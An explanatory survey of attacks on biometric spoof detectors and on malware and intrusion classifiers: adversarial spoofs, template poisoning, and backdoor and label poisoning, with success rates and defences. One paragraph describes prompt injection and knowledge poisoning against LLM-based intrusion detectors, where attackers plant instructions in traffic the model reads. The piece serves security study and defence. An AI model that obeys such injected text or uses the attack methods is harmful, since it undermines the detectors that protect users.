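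The organisers of the latest competition, described by Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025) in *LivDet2025*, supplied no training data, so entrants had to find their own. Three detectors competed on ordinary contact sensors. The table shows their errors in the track that scored detectors without a matcher, with the figure for a Dermalog scanner first in each cell and the figure for a GreenBit scanner second.

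| Detector | Live fingers rejected | Ordinary spoofs missed | ScreenSpoofs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 13.3% / 2.2% | 8.2% / 15.4% | 13.2% / 28.1% |
| Derm_C | 1.8% / 0.9% | 1.2% / 3.3% | 40.3% / 57.5% |
| jiiov | 0.9% / 1.8% | 7.1% / 6.6% | 46.2% / 48.8% |

A second track tested the detectors together with matchers. Derm_C missed 96% of all spoofs in this track, including 98% of the ordinary ones, which it had detected well in the other track. A badly set threshold or a fault in the submitted program is a more likely explanation than an inability to recognise spoofs. The complete UNIFESP system accepted only 0.2% of spoofs, but it also rejected 99.7% of the owners' attempts, which makes it useless in practice. Jiiov had the best balance, accepting 16.5% of spoofs and rejecting 19.2% of the owners' attempts.

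The competition also tested a detector that works on photographs of fingers taken with a phone camera. It was at least 95% accurate on three phone models but only 56% accurate on a fourth, which was not in its training data. On that phone it caught almost all spoofs but also rejected 93% of live fingers. These errors lock out owners rather than let in strangers, but owners who are usually locked out will probably turn the feature off.

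These tests evaluated software that companies and universities chose to submit, using spoofs made by experienced laboratories, so the error rates do not directly apply to fingerprint readers in phones or at borders. The tests show that spoof detectors still miss many spoofs of kinds they were not trained on, even when nobody designed the spoofs to mislead the detectors.

### Adversarial spoofs

An ordinary spoof copies the owner's print as closely as possible, while an adversarial spoof copies a print to which the attacker has added a perturbation calculated to make a detector classify the spoof as live. The perturbation must survive the making and scanning of the spoof and leave the owner's minutiae intact.

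Research began with attacks on digital images. *Adversarial attacks on fingerprint liveness detection* (2020) tested the fast gradient sign method and three more elaborate attacks on three convolutional spoof detectors. For the fast gradient sign method, it used perturbation budgets of 0.03 to 0.15, apparently on a 0–1 scale, or about 8 to 38 on the 0–255 scale. The attacks could make detectors accept images of spoofs as live, sometimes even when the attacker had access only to a substitute detector. Rotating, flipping or resizing an image often made the perturbation ineffective, which suggested early on that a physical attack would be harder.

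Few people saw the digital attack as a realistic threat. In *Fingerprint Adversarial Presentation Attack in the Physical Domain*, Marrone, Casula and colleagues (2021) point out that systems usually protect the connection between sensor and detector. An attacker who broke into that connection would hardly need a perturbation, because they could send a stolen image of the owner's real finger, which both the detector and the matcher should accept.

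Marrone and colleagues made physical spoofs from fingerprint images that had been altered to fool a spoof detector, and presented them to a sensor. Using prints from LivDet 2015, they fooled the detector about 28% of the time with one attempt and about 100% with ten. They also made physical copies of the original, unaltered spoofs to separate the effect of the alteration from that of the copying.

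The two success rates are consistent if the attempts are roughly independent. Ten attempts would then all fail 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%, of the time, so at least one would succeed 96% of the time. If instead 28% of the spoofs always worked and the others never did, ten attempts would be no better than one. Success therefore seems to depend largely on how the spoof meets the sensor, such as its angle and pressure. Assuming independence, an attacker would pass the detector 28% of the time if limited to one attempt, 63% if limited to three and 81% if limited to five.

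Marrone and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. A successful spoof must match the owner's fingerprint as well as pass the detector, and a follow-up study tested whether such spoofs also match.

### Against complete systems

In *Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach*, Casula, Orrù and colleagues (2024) started with 248 spoof images that a detector had correctly rejected. They designed six versions of the attack, intended to preserve the perturbation and the minutiae. They then made physical spoofs from the altered images that fooled the detector in digital form, and scanned each spoof ten times.

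The first target was the detector used to design the attack, combined with a standard matcher. This system accepted 2.8% of single scans from the most effective version of the attack as both live and matching. With ten attempts per spoof, more than half of the spoofs passed the detector, and Casula and colleagues report that more than 40% also passed the complete system. The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with the 2.8% figure, because if each attempt succeeds 2.8% of the time on average, at most 28% of spoofs can succeed within ten attempts. The two percentages probably have different denominators, such as all the original images for one and only the spoofs actually made for the other.

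The ten-attempt result against the detector is also well below the earlier figure of about 100%. One possible reason is that the original images came from one scanner model and the new scans from another, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

Casula and colleagues then tried the spoofs on eight systems from the 2019 and 2021 competitions, without using knowledge of how the systems worked. Results varied widely. The worst were for JLWLivDetD, where 93.1% of the spoofs passed the detector and 37.1% were accepted as the owner's live finger. *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021) had tested the same system on the same model of scanner with other spoofs.

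| Spoofs presented to JLWLivDetD | Passed the detector | Accepted by the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2021 competition | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| ScreenSpoof, 2021 competition | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| Adversarial, 2024 study | 93.1% | 37.1% |

The adversarial spoofs were far better than the ScreenSpoofs at passing the detector, but no better at getting into the system. The number of ScreenSpoofs that got through the complete system was about 69% of the number that passed the detector, compared with 40% for the adversarial spoofs. The perturbation may have damaged some minutiae, but the adversarial spoofs were also copies of earlier spoofs, so they could have lost detail anyway. The tests used different fingers, so small differences mean little, but on this evidence an attacker gains nothing from the more difficult adversarial method.

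The 93.1% is also surprising because even with all versions of the attack combined, including one with no perturbation, the spoofs passed the original detector only 64.4% of the time. An attack that relies only on transfer should normally work best on the model it was designed for, so JLWLivDetD was probably also weak against some other feature of these spoofs, unrelated to the calculated perturbation.

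Some adversarial spoofs scored as high as live fingers, so a threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject many legitimate users.

The 2025 competition included the first LivDet test of adversarial robustness. Orrù and colleagues used a substitute detector to digitally alter images of spoofs, then submitted them to the three contact detectors. The attack worked against jiiov on most ScreenSpoofs, raising the share that jiiov missed from 49% to 79% for one kind and from 31% to 78% for another. UNIFESP missed fewer spoofs after the attack, and in one case the share it missed fell from 28% to 6%. Derm_C could not extract features from between a third and nine-tenths of the altered images, depending on the material. A system would normally reject images if it could not extract their features.

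Orrù and colleagues attribute these differences to the detectors' designs, and suggest that jiiov's transformer responds to perturbations much as the substitute does. The test cannot confirm this because it included only one detector of each design, and each was trained on different data. The researchers also call their attacks relatively naive and expect a more determined attacker to do better.

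### Poisoning the detector's training data

An attacker who can alter the training data could instead teach the detector to accept a particular spoof. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, tested this on detectors that distinguish live faces from photographs and screens.

The attack uses one spoof image as the trigger and embeds its features in photographs of live faces, with almost no visible change. The poisoned photographs keep the label "live", so this is clean-label poisoning. A detector trained on them should accept the chosen spoof as live.

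| Test data and detector | Live images poisoned | Average error before → after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN | 50% | 12.7% → 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% → 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% → 8.0% | 43% |

Average error here is the mean of APCER and BPCER. Iwamatsu and colleagues conclude that the attack is a realistic threat and hard to notice. The PatchNet results support the second claim, but the STDN detector's error rose by more than six points, which a developer could well notice.

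The amount of training data the attacker has to poison is a larger obstacle. The attack requires replacing at least half of the live training images, whereas the medical backdoors with a known poisoning rate needed less than 3% of the training data. An attacker who controls half of the live images could probably achieve the same result more simply. The requirement may be high partly because the attack uses clean labels, which make a backdoor harder to plant.

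This experiment involved only faces. The fingerprint studies described above attacked finished detectors without altering their training data, so they give no poisoning rate for a fingerprint backdoor. Fingerprint training sets can be small, however. For each disclosed sensor in the 2023 competition, entrants received 1,250 live prints, half of which would be 625 images. The 2025 rules also led developers to use outside sources. The jiiov team, for example, combined six earlier LivDet datasets with synthetic images and its own data. Each added source gives an attacker another place to insert poisoned images, but it also reduces every other source's share of the training data.

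### Poisoning a stored template

Many systems update the owner's template after a successful login, because faces age and sensors vary. An attacker can exploit these updates through template poisoning, without altering the detector's training data. The attacker gets the system to add misleading samples to the template until the system also accepts the attacker.

As a simplified example, suppose a face-recognition network turns each photograph into a point on a line. The owner's ten enrolled photographs all lie at 0, and the system accepts any face within a distance of 1 from the average of the stored points. The attacker's face lies at 1.6, so the system rejects it. The attacker then wears a disguise that shifts their face to just under 1, and the system accepts it and adds the new point to the stored ones. This moves the average by about 1/11, so the next disguise can lie slightly further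 out. After nine additions the average has moved to about 0.62, and the system accepts the attacker without a disguise. It also still accepts the owner, whose face at 0 is within the limit, so the owner notices nothing.

If the owner had enrolled only five photographs, five additions would be enough. Some systems compare a new face with the closest stored sample instead of the average. In those systems, a single addition near 1 would let the attacker in, because 1.6 is only about 0.6 away.

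*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) tested the attack on three face-recognition networks with 1,000 attacker-victim pairs. The attacker had one photograph of the victim and used patterned glasses as the disguise. In the white-box tests, the attacker could calculate each pattern from the network but did not know the victim's template. An attack counted as successful if the system accepted at least half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses.

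The attack succeeded in over 70% of white-box cases with fewer than ten injected samples. As in the simplified example, the matching rule made a large difference. When the system used the average, one injected sample was enough for only 1% to 4% of pairs, and ten were enough for 77% to 97%. When it used the closest sample, one was enough for 38% to 61%. The system rejected the victim only slightly more often than before. In earlier research by others, the victim's rejection rate passed 40% after five injected samples, partly because the system discarded old samples. Keeping old samples therefore makes the attack harder for the victim to notice.

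In black-box tests, which used a pattern calculated on a different network, the attack succeeded in only about 15% of cases. Most failures happened at the start, because the system never accepted the disguise. The white-box success rates may also be too high, since software added the glasses to existing photographs and nobody wore them in front of a camera.

Fingerprint systems can in principle have the same weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Apple's Touch ID, a fingerprint reader, also updates its templates. But the success rates for faces are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on fingerprints. Each intermediate sample would have to be a spoof that blends two people's ridge patterns, passes the spoof detector and still matches the current template. If the matcher is based on minutiae, there may be no gradual path from one person to another as there is with faces, because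 a ridge either ends at a given point or continues. A matcher that uses a neural network's features would be more like the face systems.

An attacker who can make good spoofs of the owner's finger can get in without poisoning the template. Poisoning would mainly offer lasting access with the attacker's own finger, which a spoof detector should accept because it is real. This might be worthwhile for someone with brief access to a shared device.

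### Defences

Developers can train the detector on adversarial examples. Galli, Gravina and colleagues (2023) trained one this way in *Adversarial liveness detector* and report first place in the 2021 LivDet track that combined detectors with matchers. In the organisers' results, however, their complete system was the best only among those trained solely on the competition's data, with an average accuracy of 92.75%. Two entries from the company Dermalog, which used additional data, scored 94.08% and 96.27%.

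The competition contained no adversarial spoofs, so the result shows only that the extra examples helped the detector with unfamiliar ordinary ones. The detector still missed 60% of ScreenSpoofs on one scanner and 83% on the other. In *Fingerprint Presentation Attacks*, a joint presentation by the attacking and defending teams, Casula, Galli and colleagues (2023) explain that only the first round of adversarial training improved the detector's performance on new prints. After that, the attack algorithm had to destroy the fingerprint to fool the detector, and the detector learned nothing useful from the ruined images. Training on physical adversarial spoofs might protect better against them, but someone would have to make and scan each one.

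A system can limit the number of attempts without recognising a spoof. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Apple's Face ID allows five failed attempts before it asks for a PIN. The table shows the probability that an attacker would succeed at least once if attempts were independent.

| Success rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (complete system, attack designed on its detector) | 8% | 13% | 25% |
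| 28% (detector alone, 2021 study) | 63% | 81% | 96% |
| 37% (complete system, worst case in 2024) | 75% | 90% | 99% |

A limit of five attempts helps considerably when each attempt rarely works, but it barely protects the weakest system, so it works best alongside a good detector and matcher. If the count restarts whenever the owner logs in, an attacker with repeated access can also spread the attempts over several days. Limits are more useful against black-box template poisoning, where the attacker usually has samples rejected before the first one is accepted.

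A perturbation calculated for an image classifier has no effect on an extra sensor that measures sweat or blood pressure, so a spoof would need to fool that sensor separately. Micheletto and colleagues suggested in 2021 that large systems might need such hardware, or should enrol several fingers from each person so that an attacker needs several spoofs. In a 2017 LivDet competition for complete devices, the best device missed 1.6% of spoofs and rejected 1.3% of live fingers, though it missed 10% of the spoofs made from one material. These error rates are much lower than those in the recent software competitions, but the makers knew some of the test materials in advance and supplied their own sensors. The competition did not test adversarial spoofs.

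Template updates need their own check, because a poisoned sample has already passed the login test. The system can ask for a PIN or password before each update, as Windows Hello does, so that someone with only a disguise or a spoof cannot change the template. This is less convenient for the owner. Lovisotto and colleagues propose an automatic check based on the direction of successive updates. Poisoned samples keep moving the template towards the attacker, while ordinary changes are usually less consistent. They measured this consistency as the cosine similarity between the directions of consecutive updates, each taken from the template's average.

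The check caught over 99% of attacks by the second injected sample, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photographs. It also flagged about 5% to 8% of legitimate updates, and 11% to 15% when the owner had started wearing glasses. A false alarm need not lock anyone out, because the system can leave the template unchanged. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the check and varied the direction of the samples to avoid it. Such an attacker would probably need to inject more samples, which would give the system more chances to reject the disguise.

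## Malware and intrusion detectors

Unlike spoof detectors, which learn mostly from fingerprints collected in laboratories, malware detectors learn largely from files collected on the internet, and malware writers can add to those files.

An intrusion detector labels each network connection, or a summary of several, as normal or as part of an attack, much as a malware classifier labels files. Malware writers all want to get past the detector, whereas few patients would gain from fooling a tumour classifier. The survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) points out that network attackers can also probe a detector and adapt to what they learn.

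Malware detectors get worse with age because malware keeps changing, so developers have to update them with newly collected samples, as *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) explains. Each update gives an attacker another chance to add poisoned examples. Some intrusion detectors also store old examples and reuse them at every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a single corruption in the stored examples carries into later versions of the model.

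The attacker does have one handicap. An altered X-ray only has to look right, but an altered program has to run.

### Changing features and changing programs

Most malware classifiers take as input a list of numbers, the features x = φ(z), which software computes from the program z. In many Android detectors, each feature is 1 or 0 and records whether the app contains some component, such as a request for permission to send text messages. An attacker can calculate a change δ to the features that would make the classifier label the program harmless. But the attacker then needs a working program whose features are x + δ, and there is usually no way to invert φ to get one.

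Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe this as a gap between the feature space and the problem space, where the real programs are. They set four conditions for a real attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive automatic processing such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these conditions usually alters some features that the attacker did not mean to touch. If η stands for these side effects, the altered program z′ has the features

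φ(z′) = x + δ + η

Suppose a linear classifier gives a malicious app a score of 1.0 and reports malware for any score above zero. Adding a component that is common in harmless apps should lower the score by 1.2, to −0.2. But the component needs supporting code and an extra permission, which the classifier associates with malware, and these add 0.5. The final score is 0.3, so the classifier still reports malware. The attacker can add more components, but each has its own side effects.

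Digital images have almost no such gap, because an attacker can set every pixel separately. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack is possible only if an attack on the features exists, and that the existence of a feature attack is enough if the attacker can change every feature at will.

They then tested how much protection the gap gives, using about 170,000 Android apps and two linear classifiers, neither of them a deep network. They added code from harmless apps to malicious ones, arranged so that it never ran. Every altered app fooled the classifier, but this result excludes apps on which their editing software failed, and the attacker in this test knew everything about the classifier. The researchers checked that altered apps installed and started. They inferred that the malicious part still worked from the fact that they had only added code.

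One of the two classifiers was a hardened version that spread its decision over more features, which forced the attacker to change more of them. This didn't help, because adding more code was easy for the attacker. A limit on the number of changed features, the closest equivalent to ε for software, is therefore a poor measure of how hard an attack is. The hardened version also detected only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps before any attack, compared with 5,330 for the ordinary one.

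### How antivirus votes become labels

Developers need far more labelled files than analysts can examine by hand. Many use VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with more than 70 antivirus engines and reports each engine's verdict. They choose a threshold and label a file as malware if at least that many engines flag it.

The number of antivirus engines that must flag a file for it to count as malicious varies a good deal between datasets. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, uses a threshold of four. Pierazzi and colleagues also used four, but they counted an app as harmless only if no engine flagged it, and they discarded apps flagged by one to three. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) report in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that each malicious file in EMBER, a popular dataset of Windows programs, was flagged by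 at least 40 engines.

The votes also shift over time. In tests on hand-checked Android apps, *Maat* (2020) found that a threshold of three or four engines labeled recent apps more accurately than a threshold of one engine or half the engines, but the accuracy of such rules fluctuated within four months. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found one reason: VirusTotal regularly adds and removes engines, including some that label apps correctly. Vendors also update their engines, so the same app can get a different result later. For this reason, *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) used both a first and a second scan of its apps.

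Security companies get the uploaded files with these labels. Attackers can upload files too, but the engines assign the labels. An attacker can upload altered files that the engines still label correctly, which is clean-label poisoning, or try to make the engines mislabel a file.

### Backdoors in harmless files

Severi and colleagues studied an attacker who alters only harmless files and cannot change the labels. The trigger is a particular combination of feature values, which the attacker first adds to harmless programs and later builds into malware. As with clean-label backdoors in images, the classifier learns to associate the trigger with the harmless class. Clean-label attacks from 2026, such as *RAMP*, build on this work and aim to improve the choice of harmless files to alter.

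Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. The researchers therefore designed a trigger that works only in combination with traits that one family of malware already shares. This narrower backdoor is harder to find. A test for backdoored models that worked well on an ordinary backdoor did barely better than chance on this one.

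*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) applies poisoning to network traffic detectors. The detectors summarise each computer's connections over 30 seconds and look for signs of a botnet, a group of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal. The attacker can add connections but can't remove any.

The table gives the main results. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the detector catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. Boosted decision trees are long series of trees, each a set of yes-or-no rules that corrects the errors of the earlier trees. They are common in security work, partly because they are easier to interpret than deep networks.

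| Data | Model | Poisoning rate | Performance on clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs (EMBER) | Boosted trees | 1% | Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points on average | Over 97% |
| Windows programs (EMBER) | Neural network, four layers | 1% | Accuracy mostly close to the original 99.1% | 95% to 99%, depending on trigger size |
| 149,534 Android apps | Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.1% | F1 of 0.92 to 0.93 (0.926 without attack) | 74% to 98%, depending on the protected family |
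| Botnet traffic | Boosted trees | 0.1% | F1 changed by less than 0.04 on average | Up to 70% |
| Botnet traffic | Boosted trees | 1% | F1 changed by less than 0.04 on average | 95% |
| Botnet traffic | Neural network with features from an autoencoder | 1% | F1 changed by 0.003 | 7% |

The two results for Windows programs assume an attacker who can set any of EMBER's 2,351 features, but Severi and colleagues could freely edit only 17 of them in real files. With a trigger made from those 17 and the same 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded 17% to 44% of the time against the trees in the runs they used to test defences, and up to 59% of the time against the neural network. The triggers that blended in best with harmless files had the lowest success rates, 17% against the trees and 15% against the neural network.

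The researchers also ran a sample of the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated computer for observing suspicious programs. All the harmless files kept their label, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still caused damage. The attack is therefore much weaker in practice than the headline figures indicate, though criminals who write their own malware could design it around the trigger from the start.

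The gap mattered less for the Android apps. *Jigsaw Puzzle* also tested a trigger limited to features that real code could produce, which protected the chosen family 79% to 93% of the time in three tests. It also protected 4% to 42% of other people's malware, so the backdoor was less selective than intended. Adding correctly labelled samples of the chosen family to the training data didn't remove the backdoor. With about two-thirds of the family's samples included, the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

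In the traffic experiments, the choice of features mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, and the compressed version can serve as a list of features. With these features, the attack succeeded only 63% of the time, even at 10% poisoning. Against the same kind of neural network without the autoencoder, it succeeded about 70% of the time at much lower poisoning rates. The trigger may simply have suited the learned features badly, in which case an attacker who designed one for them would do better.

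### Could an outsider supply 6,000 files?

EMBER has 600,000 labelled training files, so a poisoning rate of 1% means 6,000 altered programs. A script could prepare and upload that many. Suitable files are also plentiful, since Severi and colleagues estimated that up to 75% of the harmless files they observed could carry the trigger. The Android attack needed only about 100 altered apps, or 0.1% of a training set of about 100,000.

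Commercial training sets are much larger, however. Severi and colleagues put them at tens to hundreds of millions of files. In a set of 100 million, 6,000 files would be only 0.006%, and poisoning 1% would take a million files, which would be hard to slip in unnoticed.

The EMBER tests used only one size of training set, so they don't show whether 6,000 poisoned files would still be enough in a larger one. For a neural network, the number of poisoned files may well matter rather than their share of the data, as with language models. Boosted trees probably behave differently. The EMBER model had 100 trees with 31 leaves each, enough for 3,000 yes-or-no rules, and training repeatedly chooses the rule that reduces the loss most. With ten times as much unpoisoned data, rules about unpoisoned files reduce the total loss about ten times as much, while a rule about the trigger reduces it no more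 than before. Training may then never choose the trigger rule unless the developer also allows more rules.

All these experiments also put every poisoned file into the training set. A vendor might discard near-duplicates, take only a few files from each source, or give more weight to files its own analysts have checked. An outsider could probably supply 6,000 files, but nobody outside the vendor knows how many it would use.

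### Making the engines give the wrong label

Many antivirus engines recognise malware by signatures, short patterns known from earlier samples, while a learned detector uses features of the whole file. A small change to a file can therefore alter many engines' verdicts while barely changing those features. If the verdicts are used as training labels, the learned detector trains on a familiar-looking file with the wrong label.

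In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) altered harmless Android apps to look malicious to antivirus engines. On average, 20 engines flagged each altered app, although it still did nothing harmful. In a dataset of 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% of the training data lowered the performance of learned detectors by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. Poisoning 0.015%, or about six of the 40,000 apps, could make a detector flag a chosen harmless app that nobody had altered, an attack that might appeal more to a dishonest competitor than to a malware author.

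Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, tried to make detectors pass malicious Windows programs as harmless and flag harmless ones as malicious, using labels from 13 real antivirus engines. They trained eight detectors, several of them deep networks, on data that included mislabelled versions of 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs. The detectors then misclassified 92% of the unaltered originals, while their average F1 score on other files barely changed.

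The paper gives the poisoning rate as 0.06% per target program, or about 100 files, but the attacker poisoned 3.7% of the training data when targeting 60 programs at once. Tests with a single target are better evidence that a small amount of poisoned data is enough. In those tests, all eight detectors accepted WannaCry, a well-known piece of ransomware, as harmless with 100 poisoned files, and half of them did with only five.

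The researchers also uploaded altered files to VirusTotal. Harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 26, well past the usual thresholds for malware. Malicious programs dropped from 52 detections to 29, so almost any developer would still label them correctly. For now, the realistic danger on VirusTotal is that an attacker gets harmless software blocked. Getting malware accepted would require fooling many more engines at once, which Yang and colleagues think may be feasible but didn't demonstrate.

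### Network traffic and language models

The lowest poisoning rate was in an attack on an intrusion detector. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a deep network with five hidden layers by altering 0.001% of its training data, which would be 100 connections in a set of ten million. Triggers based on timing, such as the total time between packets, worked almost every time even at the lowest rates, and performance on clean traffic stayed nearly the same.

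This result is further from a real attack than the botnet study's, because in many of the tests Spelter and colleagues changed only one feature in the records. In real traffic, a sender who slows down the packets also changes the length of the connection and the number of packets per second, which could weaken the trigger or make it stand out. Spelter and colleagues also tested triggers that combine two timing features, which is more realistic, but showing how well the attack works on a live network would require real packets that produce these values.

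In a newer design, a language model retrieves relevant reference text, such as descriptions of known attacks, before judging the traffic. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) addresses two threats to such systems. In knowledge poisoning, the attacker plants false text in the reference collection. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Neither changes the model's parameters, so knowledge poisoning is closer to evasion than its name suggests. It takes effect as soon as the model retrieves the planted text and stops when someone deletes that text. The poisoning rate is a poor measure of the threat, because one false passage can be enough if the model retrieves it at the right moment. Prompt injection is especially worrying for intrusion detectors because attackers write part of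 what they examine, such as the text of web requests.

### What an attacker gains by fooling one model

Security companies reply that a classifier is only one part of a product. A typical product also checks files against signatures, monitors how programs behave when they run, and uses reputation data, such as how many other computers have the same file and who published it. If a backdoor gets 95% of an attacker's malware past the classifier, and behavioural monitoring independently stops 80% of what reaches it, 19% of the malware gets past both.

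A trigger changes the file features that the classifier uses, but the malware still has to encrypt documents or steal passwords, so a monitor that watches for such actions has the same evidence as before. However, the monitor can detect these actions only once the malware is running, when some damage may already be done. Security companies use classifiers on unopened files because they can block malware before it runs.

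An attack's success rate against a classifier alone is therefore the wrong measure of a product's security. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports backdoor success rates of 90% to 100% against a neural-network malware classifier alone. It separately measures attacks that must also get past a drift detector, which flags files unlike those the classifier was trained on. None of the three main poisoning studies tested a complete commercial product.

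A layered defence protects less when one layer decides what the next examines. *Jigsaw Puzzle* describes malware classifiers as a first line of defence that passes difficult cases on to slower analysis, such as human inspection. A backdoor makes malware look like an easy case, so if the product passes on only doubtful files, no analyst will examine that malware.

The layers of a defence can also fail together. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proposes combining models in several layers to defend against altered inputs. This may work against evasion, but models that learn from the same poisoned data can all acquire the same backdoor. Severi and colleagues designed a trigger on a neural network and used it to poison the boosted trees, whose accuracy on malware with the trigger still fell by about 82%. The VirusTotal test is more encouraging, since 29 engines on average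 still detected an altered malware file. But most people run only one antivirus product, which could be among the 23 that no longer did.

Extra layers of defense do little to help a developer when a poisoned detector flags their harmless program. If any layer can block a file, each new layer adds another chance that a harmless file will be blocked. Reputation data would probably clear a program that millions of people already use, but not a small company's first release.

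## Why sensitive health and security data raise the stakes

People who want special protection for medical and security models usually give four reasons. Errors in these settings cost more, nobody can replace some of the data after a theft, secrecy makes attacks harder to find, and a poisoned model can leak information about the people whose records trained it. The conclusion is that the expected harm is larger than for, say, a model that sorts holiday photographs. Expected harm is a product:

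chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does

The four reasons bear on different parts of this product, and each has a serious objection.

### Costly errors and the people who check them

A medical model's mistake can do far more harm than a photo app's, because a missed tumour can grow for two years before anyone looks again. A common objection is that a medical model rarely decides alone, so an attacker would also have to fool the clinician who sees the same image.

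A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how valuable such a check can be. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*).

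The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Doctors diagnose an interval cancer after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
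| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The difference in interval cancers could be chance, but the gain in detection is well established. Radiologists with software did better than pairs of radiologists without it.

The reading workload also fell by 44%, according to Lund University. Ordinary screening takes at least two readings per woman, so the AI group needed about 1.1, which means the software assigned nearly nine in ten women to a single reader.

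That weakens the objection. An attacker who lowers a tumour's score from 10 to 9 removes the second radiologist's reading, and probably the mark on the image too. If each radiologist independently missed 20% of tumours of some kind, two together would miss only 4%. Radiologists tend to miss the same difficult tumours, so the real difference is smaller. A person still looks at every mammogram, though, and would probably find most visible tumours whatever the score.

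An attack that lowered the scores of a few cancers would not stand out, because some cancers score below the maximum of 10 without any attack. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the older of two versions gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%.

The outcomes would not clearly reveal an attack either. If an attack had caused ten more interval cancers in the AI group, the total would have been 92, against 93 in the comparison group, and the trial would have looked mildly disappointing. The researchers also had to wait two years for the count.

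Patients also lose a benefit if fear of attacks keeps the software out of clinics. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, or about 74 more across the whole group. An attacker would have to hide that many before screening with AI found fewer cancers than screening without it.

The human check may not last. The 2026 review also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which one radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone came close (a ratio of 0.98, with a plausible range of 0.93 to 1.04). A health service short of radiologists therefore has reason to cut human reading further. The premise that errors do more harm in this setting is sound, and human checking becomes a weaker objection to it as the software improves.

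In fingerprint security, the second check is usually the matcher, which does little to stop a good spoof. Phones are also unlocked without anyone supervising.

### Data that nobody can replace

A bank can cancel a stolen card number within minutes. A person has ten fingerprints for life, and a past diagnosis stays true.

In 2015 intruders stole background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on federal employees. *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (Schumach, 2015) raised the estimated number of people whose fingerprints were stolen from 1.1 million to about 5.6 million, out of 21.5 million people affected by the theft. The government offered everyone affected protection against identity theft, which can help with a misused Social Security number but can't change a person's fingerprints.

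The *Notice of Data Breach* from NYC Health + Hospitals, the New York public hospital system, lists fingerprints and palm prints among the kinds of data involved, along with diagnoses, medications, test results and images. Biometric Update reported that an intruder had access to the system from about November 25, 2025 to February 11, 2026, and copied files. The hospitals noticed suspicious activity on February 2, nine days before the access ended.

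The hospital system told the US health department that the breach affected at least 1.8 million people, a total that includes people whose prints were not taken. The system treats over a million patients a year, according to a letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2026), which oversees health policy. In July an extortion group claimed to hold data on more than 12 million people and published screenshots that appeared to include HIV records and mental health diagnoses. SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026) reports that neither the hospitals nor any regulator had confirmed the larger figure.

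Both incidents were ordinary thefts of files, not attacks on machine-learning models, but a thief could use the files in later attacks. A stolen fingerprint can be the starting point for a spoof, and an attacker can train a substitute model on stolen scans and their diagnoses, then use it to prepare an evasion attack.

The objection is that a stolen fingerprint image is not enough to gain access. Thieves usually have to turn the image into a physical spoof, which a good spoof detector should reject. Schumach similarly said in 2015 that federal experts thought the ability to misuse the prints was limited, but that this could change as technology developed. The government set up a group that included the FBI to watch for new ways to misuse them.

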